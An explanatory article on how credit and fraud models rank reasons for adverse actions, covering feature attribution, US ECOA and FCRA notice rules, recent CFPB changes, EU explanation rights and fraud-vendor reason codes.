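# Adverse-action reason codes in credit and fraud decisions: how models rank the reasons for a denial, and what happens when the ranking changes

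## What a reason code is and why its rank decides whether it is disclosed

A reason code is a short code that stands for a standard sentence about why a credit score or lending decision was unfavourable. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores in the United States, publishes a list of more than a hundred (FICO, 2025). For example, code 14 stands for "Length of time accounts have been established" and code 08 for "Too many inquiries last 12 months". When an American lender turns down an application, federal law requires it to give the applicant the principal reasons, or at least to mention the right to ask for them. A lender that uses a statistical model usually calculates how much each part of the applicant's record counted against the application, ranks the results and reports the top few, most often four, without the numbers. If it reports four, the applicant won't learn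 about the fifth factor from the letter, even if that factor counted almost as much as the fourth.

### Scores, scorecards and thresholds

A credit score summarises how likely a person is to repay a debt. FICO and its main competitor, VantageScore, both use a scale from 300 to 850, where a higher number means a safer borrower. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research centre FinRegLab drew up in discussion with a group of banks, lists the usual ingredients: whether the person has paid on time, how much of their available credit they are using, how long they have had credit, what kinds of account they have, and how many of those accounts are new. Many lenders also build their own models.

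Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers had adopted it. Before scoring, loan officers relied on their own judgement, often applying a series of tests, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. An application that failed one test might go no further, and that test was then the reason for the denial. In a scoring system, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so an applicant with a short credit history may still be approved if everything else is in order. When the total is too low, several different improvements might each have raised it enough, so there is no single failed test to cite and someone has to work out the reasons afterwards.

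Reasons are easy to rank in the simplest scoring system, the scorecard, a table that gives points for each answer and adds them up. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes a small scorecard with two characteristics. Monthly income is worth between −4 points (up to 3,000) and 5 points (10,000 or more). A person who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gets 8 points, a person who has been late once gets −13, and a person who has been late two or more times gets −29. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month gets −3 points for income and, if they have been late once, −13 for payment history. Compared with the highest score for each characteristic, this applicant has lost 8 points for income and 21 for the late payment, so the late payment is the bigger reason.

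A lender turns a score into a decision by setting an approval threshold. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants at 700 or above, rejects those below 600, and looks more closely at everyone in between. A rejection is the standard case of an adverse action. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013) also includes closing an existing account, making certain unfavourable changes to its terms, and refusing to raise a credit limit when the customer has applied for a higher one.

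The applicant then receives a fairly bland letter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the rules on these notices, provides sample letters. Its *Sample Form C-3* (2022) tells the applicant that the application did not score enough points and lists four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report. It gives no amounts for these reasons. The lender also doesn't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

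The same form has a second list lower down, which gives the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. It resembles the list of principal reasons and often overlaps with it, but it explains the score, not the lender's decision. Ammermann points out that a lender may refuse a loan because of the applicant's income or employment, which may have nothing to do with the credit score.

### From the score to the notice

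Modern credit models are often machine-learning models rather than scorecards. In a machine-learning model, high card balances may affect the output a lot in one file and only a little in another, depending on what else the file contains, so there is no table of points to subtract from. Lenders instead use feature attribution, a calculation that divides the model's output among its inputs and gives each input a number, called its contribution. The calculation compares the applicant with a reference, which may be an approved applicant, an invented profile or the average of a group. There are several competing methods for dividing the output fairly when inputs interact, and the best known is the Shapley value.

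With contributions available, the route from score to notice has six steps.

1. The model turns the applicant's record into a score, and the lender compares the score with its threshold.
2. For a declined applicant, the attribution method calculates how much each input contributed to the gap between the applicant and the reference.
3. The lender combines inputs that measure much the same thing into factors, each with one reason code. Some methods form these groups first and calculate contributions for whole groups.
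4. The system sorts the factors by contribution, with the most damaging first, and discards any that worked in the applicant's favour.
5. It keeps the factors above the selection cut-off, usually the top four.
6. It replaces each remaining code with its standard sentence.

Grouping related inputs has a large effect on the reasons an applicant reads. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) worked through a simulated credit-card applicant whose predicted chance of default was 86%, far above the 25% at which their hypothetical lender stopped approving. They measured each input's contribution in log-odds, the scale on which such models usually add up risk. The four largest were the number of accounts late in the past year (1.85), the amount past due (1.71), the age of the credit history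 (1.57) and the number of accounts late in the past six months (0.98). Three of those four concern late payment. When Nair and colleagues treated the late-payment inputs as one factor, its contribution was 4.48, with credit age second at 1.79. Nothing else counted against the applicant, so grouping reduced the list of reasons from four to two.

Some scoring systems merge reasons less thoroughly. myFICO's consumer guide, *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, says that one missed payment can produce several codes, such as one for how recent it was and another for how severe.

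A lender can also make a mistake at the last step. It must not simply tick the closest sentence on a standard form; the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The contributions are not used after step 5. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish an attribution, which gives every factor a value, from what they call a selected rationale, which only singles out some factors as important. The lender computes an attribution and sends the applicant a selected rationale.

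### An invented example

Suppose that five factors count against an applicant and the lender's notice has room for four. The numbers below are made up, but the codes are FICO's and show what sort of sentence each factor would produce.

| Factor | FICO code | Current model | Every number doubled | New model version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card utilisation (balances relative to limits) | 10 | 42 (1st) | 84 (1st) | 40 (1st) |
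| Short credit history | 14 | 31 (2nd) | 62 (2nd) | 32 (2nd) |
| Recently opened accounts | 09 | 18 (3rd) | 36 (3rd) | 17 (4th) |
| Past-due payments | 21 | 17 (4th) | 34 (4th) | 16 (**5th, omitted**) |
| Accounts with balances | 05 | 16 (**5th, omitted**) | 32 (**5th, omitted**) | 18 (3rd) |

Under the current model, the notice lists card utilisation, short history, recently opened accounts and past-due payments. Doubling every contribution would put the applicant twice as far from the reference, a very different financial position, but the notice would be identical.

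Now the lender replaces the model with a new version, perhaps refitted on another year of data, and the same person applies again with the same record. No contribution moves by more than 2, and the total goes from 124 to 123. But "accounts with balances" rises from fifth place to third, and "past-due payments" drops off the notice. An applicant who is told about past-due payments may check the credit report for a late payment that never happened, while one who is told about accounts with balances is more likely to pay off a couple of small cards.

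### What order keeps and what it loses

The notice depends only on the order of the contributions, so any change that preserves the order leaves the notice the same. In the example, card utilisation alone could triple from 42 to 126, more than the other four factors combined, and the letter would not change. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show algebraically that multiplying a model's output by a positive constant multiplies every contribution by the same constant, so the leading factor still ranks first. They add the condition that the applicants used for comparison must stay the same. If a lender picks its reference group by how close people's scores are to the threshold, rescaling the scores may bring different people into the group, and the order is no longer guaranteed to hold.

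A change in order, by contrast, shows up all at once, because past-due payments is either a stated reason or it isn't. If no contribution moves by more than some amount *d*, two factors can change places only if the gap between them is no more than 2*d*, because the higher one can fall by *d* while the lower one rises by *d*. Fourth and fifth place in the example are a near-tie, only 1 point apart, so shifts of just over half a point are enough to swap them. Short credit history, at 31, is 15 points above fifth place and would stay on the notice unless contributions moved by at least 7.5.

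The effect of a near-tie between two reasons depends on where they rank as well as how close they are. If the first and second reasons swap places, the applicant sees the same reasons in a different order. Consumers have grounds to take that order seriously, because FICO (2023) tells them that the first factor listed affected their score the most. A swap at the cut-off changes which reasons the applicant sees. Near-ties can also occur above fourth place. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a simulated lending system with several overlapping measures of income, in which 43.2% of denied applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models produced it.

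The amounts still matter. They determine the order, and a little noise will not reverse a factor at 42 and one at 16. They also carry information that the order leaves out. *Reason Codes 101*, a guide to VantageScore's codes, shows a sample score of 705 with four ranked codes, then explains that a person with 827 will get codes as well. A score of 705 is 145 points short of the maximum and 827 is only 23 short, so some of the reasons given to the second person may be close to trivial. The amounts can also differ widely within a single denial. For another of Nair and colleagues' simulated applicants, credit age made up 59% of the gap from the reference, recent inquiries 36%, balances 4% and utilisation 0.5%. Nair and colleagues named only credit age and inquiries as the explanation. A lender that filled all four lines would have listed utilisation as well, and the applicant could not have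 told from the list that credit age mattered more than a hundred times as much.

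## What the law requires lenders to disclose, and in what order

The two lists in a denial letter come from two federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination by lenders, entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a denial. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law regulating credit bureaus and the businesses that use their reports, entitles the applicant to the key factors that lowered the credit score. The FCRA list must be in order of importance, while the ECOA list must contain the right reasons but can give them in any order. Swapping the first and second factors therefore makes only the FCRA list wrong, but confusing the fourth with the fifth can put the wrong factor on either list.

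### The reasons for the decision

Regulation B, which the CFPB now administers, sets out the details of the ECOA notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't meet this standard by writing that the applicant didn't meet its internal policies or reach a passing score. Either statement would be true of nearly everyone a scoring system turns down and wouldn't give them anything to check or change.

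Regulation B doesn't define "principal". It sets no minimum contribution and gives no instructions for two factors that are almost equal. The CFPB's official commentary leaves the number of reasons open but adds that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant" (comment 1). It also forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason (comment 4).

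These two comments support different choices when factors nearly tie at the cut-off. The invented applicant in the previous section had a fourth factor at 17 and a fifth at 16. If 17 makes a factor a principal reason, it is hard to see why 16 would not, and Regulation B allows the lender to list a fifth reason. Most lenders stop at four anyway, and the first comment gives them some support. But that comment is only advice about what helps applicants, whereas lenders are required to disclose every principal reason. A lender may also list fewer than four reasons, as Nair and colleagues did, because Regulation B doesn't require it to add trivial ones.

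The reasons a lender lists must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender whose model has no income input can't tell an applicant that income was too low. The commentary also bars lenders from replacing a strange reason with a sensible one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

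Under the third comment, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. An applicant can guess the direction of "length of residence", but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few. A lawful ECOA list can therefore give only the names of the factors, in no particular order and without amounts or directions.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. Under the fifth comment, a lender can select them by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to either one, though the comment doesn't define that term. Because the two comparison groups can have different averages, a lender that switched from one to the other could send the same applicant a different list without changing the model, and both lists could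 comply.

Some denials bypass the ranking altogether. If a lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, for example, it must name the bankruptcy, and it doesn't matter where bankruptcy would have ranked among the model's factors. Other lenders combine a score with a human review, and the reasons must then come from the stage that the applicant failed:

- If the score sinks the application, the reasons come from the factors in the scoring system.
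- If the application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same items.
- If the score falls in a grey band and an officer then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The CFPB repeats its advice that a combined total of more than four is unlikely to help.

When a denial rests on both a numerical ranking and a person's judgement, the lender has to combine the two, and the commentary contains no formula for doing so. Two applicants with identical records could also get different reasons because a loan officer reviewed only one of the applications.

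The applicant may have to ask for the reasons. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send its decision. It can include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant they have 60 days to request them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may give the whole notice orally. Businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

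### The key factors behind the score

Section 609(f) of the FCRA (§ 1681g of the U.S. Code) requires a credit bureau to give people who ask for their credit score both the score and "all of the key factors that adversely affected the credit score", up to four. Section 615(a) (§ 1681m) requires a lender that used a credit score in turning someone down to send that person the score, the range of possible scores, the key factors, the date of the score and the name of whoever provided it.

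The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required denial notices to include the credit score and its key factors, starting in July 2011. The Federal Reserve Board, which was still in charge of Regulation B, revised the sample letters in a 2011 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity*. According to the rule, several lenders had asked to disclose only the factors that substantially affected the score, arguing that a full list would be expensive and would confuse people. Another commenter wanted lenders to list every factor that had affected the score. The Board refused the lenders' request because the statute requires the top four factors whether or not their effect was substantial.

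The two laws therefore treat small factors differently. An ECOA list can end after two reasons if only two were principal, but an FCRA list must name four factors if at least four lowered the score, even slightly. When the fourth and fifth factors are nearly tied, a lender can include both in the ECOA list, but must omit one from the FCRA list because Congress capped the key factors at four.

The cap has one exception. If the number of inquiries (the occasions on which someone obtained the person's credit report) lowered the score, the list must include it regardless of the limit. Suppose that inquiries had also cost the invented applicant 3 points. The FCRA list would then contain these factors:

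1. Card utilisation (42)
2. Short credit history (31)
3. Recently opened accounts (18)
4. Past-due payments (17)
5. Number of inquiries (3)

"Accounts with balances" is missing from the list although, at 16, it counted more than five times as much as inquiries. Lenders objected in 2011 that a factor outside the top four has only a marginal effect and that listing it could confuse consumers. The Board replied that it had no choice under the statute. A reader therefore can't treat a five-line FCRA list as the top five factors, because inquiries may have ranked fifth or fifteenth.

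### Where the ordering requirement comes from

Section 609(f)(2)(B) creates the duty to rank the key factors. It defines them as everything relevant that lowered the person's score, listed "in the order of their importance", and it measures importance by how much each factor changed the score. Section 615(a) doesn't repeat these words, but the definition still applies because the lender must send the items in section 609(f)(1), which include the key factors. If a lender approves a loan but, because of a credit report, offers materially worse terms than many other customers get, it generally has to send the ordered list too.

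Regulation B doesn't require lenders to list the reasons for a denial in any particular order, and neither do any of the nine official comments on its specific-reasons paragraph. Ranking matters for the ECOA list only because the lender has to identify the principal reasons, usually by comparing how much each one contributed to the decision. The lender could then list those reasons alphabetically and still comply. The first reason listed may well be the most serious, since many systems print reasons in ranked order, but the law doesn't guarantee it.

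The FCRA ranks factors by their effect on the score but doesn't explain how to measure that effect. On a scorecard, a lender might count the points an applicant lost compared with the best possible answer or with the average person's answer, and these two methods can rank the same factors differently. The fifth comment to Regulation B does give two example methods, but the Board noted in 2011 that no regulations implemented the FCRA's requirements for denial notices in section 615(a).

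Under the statute, the key factors are those that lowered the score "in the model used". If a bureau replaces one version of its score with another and a person's second and third factors trade places, each list can be correct for its own version. Both statutes require the reasons to be true of the model that produced the score or decision, but neither requires them to stay the same from one model to the next.

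Section 615 also protects a lender from liability for a violation if it can show that it maintained reasonable procedures to comply. If a calculation error reversed two key factors in a batch of letters, the legal question would mainly be whether the lender had reasonable checks in place.

### How one denial produces two different lists

Whether the FCRA list appears depends on what counts as a credit score. Congress defined a credit score as a number or category, produced by a statistical tool, that a lender uses to predict credit behaviour such as default. The definition excludes some mortgage scores that are also based on things like the down payment. The Federal Reserve Board read this exclusion more broadly, so that a lender's own score is not a credit score if it uses any information from outside the credit report. Scores that predict something other than credit behaviour, such as a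 false identity, are not credit scores either.

Many lenders' own models combine application data with a credit bureau's score. For example, a hypothetical car-loan lender's model uses income, employment, down payment and the bureau score. The lender denies the applicant from the earlier example. Because the lender's own score uses information from outside the credit report, the FCRA list must give the reasons for the bureau score, while the ECOA list must give the reasons for the lender's decision. The contributions below are invented and would not appear in the letter, and the two columns use different scales.

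| Line | Reasons for the denial (lender's model) | Key factors (bureau score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Debt payments relative to income: 34 | Card utilisation: 42 |
| 2 | Bureau score: 27 | Short credit history: 31 |
| 3 | Time in current job: 15 | Recently opened accounts: 18 |
| 4 | Size of down payment: 9 | Past-due payments: 17 |
| 5 | | Number of inquiries: 3 |

The two lists share no items, but everything on the right contributed to the second item on the left. Someone who read only the right-hand list might pay down a credit card and reapply without learning that the biggest obstacle was the size of their debt payments compared with their income.

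The second line on the left is hard to word. Regulation B prohibits a lender from citing a failing score on its own scoring system, but none of the nine comments settles how to describe a bureau score that was one input among several. "Credit score" is accurate because the model scored that factor, but it isn't very specific. The lender can't rely on the right-hand list instead, because under the commentary the key factors don't satisfy the ECOA requirement. In a related example, the CFPB says that a lender that rejects someone for overdue debts must name the overdue debts, not just disclose that it used a credit report. That suggests the lender should name whatever lowered the score, although the example doesn't involve a score.

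In 2011, lenders asked the Board to let them print one list when the two lists were the same, or refer the reader from one list to the other. The Board refused because it thought separate lists would be clearer.

The two lists can also change independently. If the car-loan lender refits its own model, the left-hand list may change while the right-hand list stays the same. If the bureau releases a new version of its score, both lists may change, because the lender's calculation includes the bureau score. The lender may not know how the bureau determined its key factors. The Board accepted that a lender could rely on the factors a bureau supplies with a score, since the bureau is in the best position to identify them, but the lender remains responsible for the disclosure.

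The contents of the two lists depend on which credit scores the lender uses. If a lender's own model uses only credit-report data, its output is a credit score. If the lender uses no other credit score, the key factors must explain that one, so both lists describe the same model, though they may still differ in length and order. A lender that uses both its own credit score and a bureau's may choose which to disclose, so two lenders with the same model, bureau score and applicant could lawfully send different key factors. A lender that uses no credit score sends no key factors.

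Under the Board's test, a lender has used a score if the score played any role in the denial, even a minor one. Someone with an excellent score who is turned down because of low income may therefore receive four key factors that each lowered the score by only a few points and had little to do with the decision.

The timing can add to the confusion. A lender that tells applicants only that they can request the reasons for a denial must still send the score and its key factors straight away. These applicants first see a ranked list of what lowered their score, and learn why the lender turned them down only if they write back and ask.

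### What the notices are for

In its 1976 report on amendments to the ECOA, the Senate Banking Committee gave three purposes for the statement of reasons. Lenders who know they must explain a denial are less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn where their credit standing is weak. They also get a chance to correct the information if the lender relied on something wrong or incomplete.

The order of the reasons matters more for some of these purposes than for others. To deter discrimination, the list must include the real reasons, but it makes little difference whether a suspicious one comes first or third. This is why Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the real reasons even when one is puzzling, such as the age of a car. A puzzling reason may be the one that an applicant, a lawyer or a regulator wants to investigate.

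Educating applicants depends much more on order. A person who can work on only one problem at a time needs to know which one held the application back most, but ECOA doesn't require lenders to rank the reasons they list. The key factors are ranked, but they concern the credit score. In the car-loan example, the applicant can rely on the order of the factors that lowered the bureau score, but the reasons for the denial may be in any order.

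The list of reasons can help an applicant correct an error only if the mistaken item appears somewhere on it, and items below the cut-off don't. The FCRA provides a safeguard that doesn't depend on the ranking, by requiring the notice to tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the credit report within 60 days and the right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. An applicant whose false late payment ranked fifth can still find it by reading the report. But the report contains only the bureau's data. If the lender entered the applicant's income incorrectly and income ranked fifth, neither the notice nor the credit report would reveal the mistake.

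The Board had this safeguard in mind when it arranged the sample letters. A lender had asked it to put the score before the information about the credit report, but the Board kept the report information first because it considered the main purpose of the notices to be alerting people that a report had led to the adverse action.

### What has changed since 2025

The text of the notice requirement has not changed, but the CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance on it, including two circulars on adverse-action notices that its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms, told enforcement agencies that a lender could not excuse vague or missing reasons by saying its model was too complicated to explain. It also warned that explanations produced after the fact by a separate method are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their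 accuracy. Circular 2023-03 covered the misuse of the checklists on sample forms.

The withdrawals had limited legal effect, because circulars explain duties that exist elsewhere. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models, and the commentary still requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. The warning about checklists remains in the regulation's appendix, where the CFPB protects lenders that use the sample forms only if they use them properly. The withdrawals removed the explicit application of these rules to machine learning, including the remark about approximate explanations, which had no counterpart in the commentary. On the same day, the agency withdrew a 2022 opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit, but the regulation still gives lenders 30 days to notify a customer after taking adverse action on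 an existing account.

In 2026 the CFPB made a larger change. It published a rule amending Regulation B on 22 April, effective 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a short review by Congress's audit office. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

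The amendments to Regulation B did not change the duty to give reasons. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the amendments, lists adverse-action notices among the unchanged parts. The CFPB's own page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still includes notification of adverse action among the topics covered.

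Even so, the rule reduces what some applicants can do with a notice. A lender's letters might regularly cite length of residence, a factor that excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Before July 2026, Regulation B recognised a claim on that pattern alone, unless the lender could show a business need that no less harmful method would meet as well. The CFPB now accepts a claim against a neutral-looking factor only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. A list of reasons can show that the factor counted but can hardly prove why the lender chose it. The NCLC points out that claims about discriminatory effects remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other credit under some state laws.

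The courts may restore the old test. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia to overturn the rule, but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the NCLC, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both suits challenge the April amendments, so a win for the plaintiffs would not change the notice duty.

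In May 2026 the CFPB also changed a separate part of Regulation B, under which lenders report data on small-business loans. Lenders no longer have to tell the agency their reasons for denials. A small business can still obtain the reasons for its own denial, but the agency will not collect the data that would have shown which reasons lenders give most often.

### Explanations without a ranked list

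Colorado's amended law on artificial intelligence, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is one of the recent laws that give people a right to an explanation without requiring lenders to pick out and rank the main factors. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, so lenders have to consider automated decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. The rules also set out when a company may refuse a request for human review. The ECOA and the FCRA don't give rejected applicants a right to human review.

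In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company behind the assessment had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

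Unlike a reason code, the kind of explanation the Court suggested would directly address what would have changed the outcome. The top-ranked factor may be too small to change the outcome by itself, while a lower-ranked factor may be the one that a person can realistically change. This kind of explanation might also be more stable at a near-tie, because swapping the fourth and fifth factors doesn't necessarily alter what would have got the application approved.

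Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers may ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. Human intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing, a chance for the consumer to give their own view, and a review of the decision. The directive does not specify how many factors the explanation must list or in what order.

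Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. "Main elements" resembles "principal reasons", but the Act sets no limit of four and requires no ranking. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. Postponing the classification could delay the right in practice even if Article 86's own date stayed the same.

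## When a fraud model's decision must be explained

Lenders also turn people down because they suspect fraud, often using a separate model from the one that predicts default. American law has no general exemption for these decisions. Under Regulation B, refusing a credit application because of a fraud score is an adverse action. Closing a credit account for that reason usually is too, but declining a single card purchase generally isn't. The FCRA requires its own notice if the decision relied on a consumer report. A consumer report is information from a credit bureau or similar agency that bears on a person's credit, character or way of life and is used to help decide whether they qualify.

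A fraud score isn't a credit score under the FCRA, so the law doesn't require a ranked list of key factors for it. A lender explaining a fraud decline must give the right reasons but can list them in any order.

### A refused application

Under Regulation B, refusing to grant credit on roughly the terms requested is an adverse action, with five exclusions. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the text, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), lists them: changes the customer agreed to, action over inactivity or missed payments on the account, refusals to authorise a transaction at the point of sale, refusals of credit that the law prohibits, and refusals of credit that the lender doesn't offer. None mentions fraud. The regulation defines an applicant as "any person who requests" credit, which seems to include even an impostor.

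In 2003, when the U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators issued the rule that makes banks verify new customers' identities, they said that a bank that investigates someone and declines to open an account must follow the adverse-action provisions of both the ECOA and the FCRA. Commenters had asked them to confirm that the bank would owe no adverse-action notice. A bank might make a similar argument for skipping the notice when it can't identify an applicant, on the grounds that the law prohibits it from lending to that person.

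Whether the FCRA applies depends on where the information came from. In *How Can You Determine Someone's Creditworthiness* (2021), Cook, general counsel of SentiLink, which sells fraud scores to lenders, argues that a lender can reject a suspicious identity without sending an adverse-action notice. Cook reasons that a lender can't judge the creditworthiness of someone it hasn't identified. Cook cites two appeals court rulings. The FCRA did not cover identity information from a data company in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), but it did cover identity information that a credit bureau supplied with a credit report in *Cortez v. TransUnion* (2010). Cook considers SentiLink to be in the same position as Thomson Reuters.

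Socure, another seller of fraud scores, takes the same position. Its *Consumer Reports Data* tells lenders they can automatically decline applicants based on its scores if the identity check comes first and is clearly separate from the credit decision. That separation can be hard to see in practice. Climb, a company that finances students' courses, says in its help page *Understanding SentiLink Fraud Screening* that SentiLink's scores run automatically "during the underwriting process".

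If the two companies are right, a mismatched Social Security number could trigger an FCRA notice if a credit bureau reports it but not if a fraud vendor does. Both companies have a commercial interest in this reading, and neither addresses Regulation B, which requires reasons for a denial wherever the information came from. The argument therefore doesn't fully support Cook's conclusion that lenders can skip the notice.

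The FCRA also imposes a weaker duty when information comes from an outside source that isn't a consumer reporting agency. A lender that denies consumer credit because of such information must tell the person that they have 60 days to ask what kind of information it was. This duty applies only if the information bears on matters such as character or personal characteristics, and Socure maintains that identity data doesn't. Where the duty does apply, the official commentary quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures* lets the lender answer without disclosing the source or the criteria it used.

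When the CFPB was planning to widen the FCRA's scope, three trade groups asked it to exempt fraud detection and identity checks, according to Dodd Frank Update. The CFPB published its proposal in December 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025, so the older definitions still apply.

A lender can't deny an application solely because the applicant's credit report has a fraud alert. People who fear identity theft can place these alerts, and a lender that sees one must take reasonable steps to verify the applicant's identity before granting credit. In 2006 the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, found that some lenders were rejecting these applicants without trying to verify them. It called this unlawful discrimination because the ECOA protects people who use their rights under consumer credit law.

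### A declined card purchase

A card issuer that blocks a suspicious purchase usually doesn't have to explain why under Regulation B, because of the point-of-sale exclusion. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives the example of a card used excessively in a short period, suggesting fraud. A purchase within an existing credit limit also isn't an application for credit. The exclusion doesn't apply if the refusal amounts to closing the account or changing its terms, or if the customer had applied for a higher limit.

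The FCRA defines adverse action more broadly, with a catch-all for decisions that go against a consumer in a transaction the consumer started, which could include a declined purchase. But the notice is due only if the decision relied on a consumer report, and the U.S. Code's definition of that term excludes a company's report of its own dealings with the customer. An issuer that declines a purchase because it looks odd in the issuer's own records therefore does not have to send an FCRA notice.

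A shop that refuses a cheque may be in a different position. Ammermann explains that Congress added the catch-all in 1996 to overturn an official interpretation that let a business refuse a cheque because of a consumer report without telling the customer. Two people refused at the same till on suspicion of fraud can therefore have different rights, depending on how they tried to pay and whose data prompted the suspicion.

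### A closed or restricted account

Closing a credit account is an adverse action under Regulation B unless the lender is closing all or nearly all accounts of that class. Regulation B also has an exclusion for missed payments, so if a fraudster has run up a balance and stopped paying, the lender can close the delinquent account without a notice. The exclusion doesn't apply if the account is up to date and the lender merely suspects fraud. According to the CFPB, it also doesn't apply if the account was once delinquent but the customer has since caught up.

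The rule is less clear for temporary restrictions. Blocking one purchase falls under the point-of-sale exclusion, while permanently cutting a credit limit is an unfavourable change in terms. A three-week freeze while the bank investigates has features of both, and neither the definition nor its official comments give a length of time after which a freeze becomes a change in terms.

Regulation B doesn't cover deposit accounts, because they aren't credit. Compliance Action (2002), a trade newsletter, explained that a bank that refuses to open an account because of a consumer report must say that it used the report and who supplied it, but doesn't have to give reasons, even if the customer asks. If the bank has also filed a suspicious activity report with the government, federal law forbids it to tell the customer about the filing.

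### Codes written for investigators

Fraud scores also come with reason codes, but these mostly help staff decide what to check. SentiLink describes its system in an undated white paper. The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and estimates whether an application uses a synthetic identity, meaning a name, birth date and Social Security number that don't belong to one real person. The model uses the application, address and identity histories, and applications to SentiLink's other clients. For instance, it might detect that someone else recently applied with the same Social Security number.

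SentiLink returns each score with codes for the three factors that affected it most, in ranked order. Unlike credit reason codes, some of these may be in the applicant's favour, and each is labelled with its direction. A lender that copied all three into a denial letter could cite a factor that helped the applicant. SentiLink tells clients not to show the codes to consumers in adverse-action notices.

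Listing only the top three codes causes the same problem as listing only the top four in a credit notice. SentiLink's example is R004, which covers whether the Social Security number fits the applicant's birth date. If R004 is missing from the list, the number may still not fit, because other factors may have counted for more. An investigator who checked only the listed items could miss a real mismatch that ranked fourth. SentiLink therefore advises against building decision rules on the codes.

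A code's rank is also a poor guide to how serious the suspicion is. In the white paper's sample response, from April 2023, all three codes are labeled "more fraudy", but the score is 175, and SentiLink puts the fraud rate for scores below 400 at 0%.

By contrast, *Sigma Identity Fraud*, Socure's documentation for a stolen-identity model, describes its reason codes as yes-or-no indicators of conditions that applied to the person. The codes show which conditions contributed to the score, but not how much each one counted. The model uses hundreds of predictors, and the codes cover only those most useful to a reviewer, so two applications with the same score can have different codes, according to Socure's *Reason Codes & Score Interpretation*. The codes also depend on what the lender submits, so an application without a phone number has no phone-related codes. A high score can come with no codes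 at all, according to Socure's *FAQs*, because the model may rate an application as risky even if it meets none of the predefined conditions. A lender that denied credit based on that score would still owe the applicant specific reasons under Regulation B.

Socure advises reviewers to look for clusters of related codes, such as mismatches in the name, birth date and Social Security number. Investigators can use this repetition as evidence, although related inputs are better merged in a credit notice.

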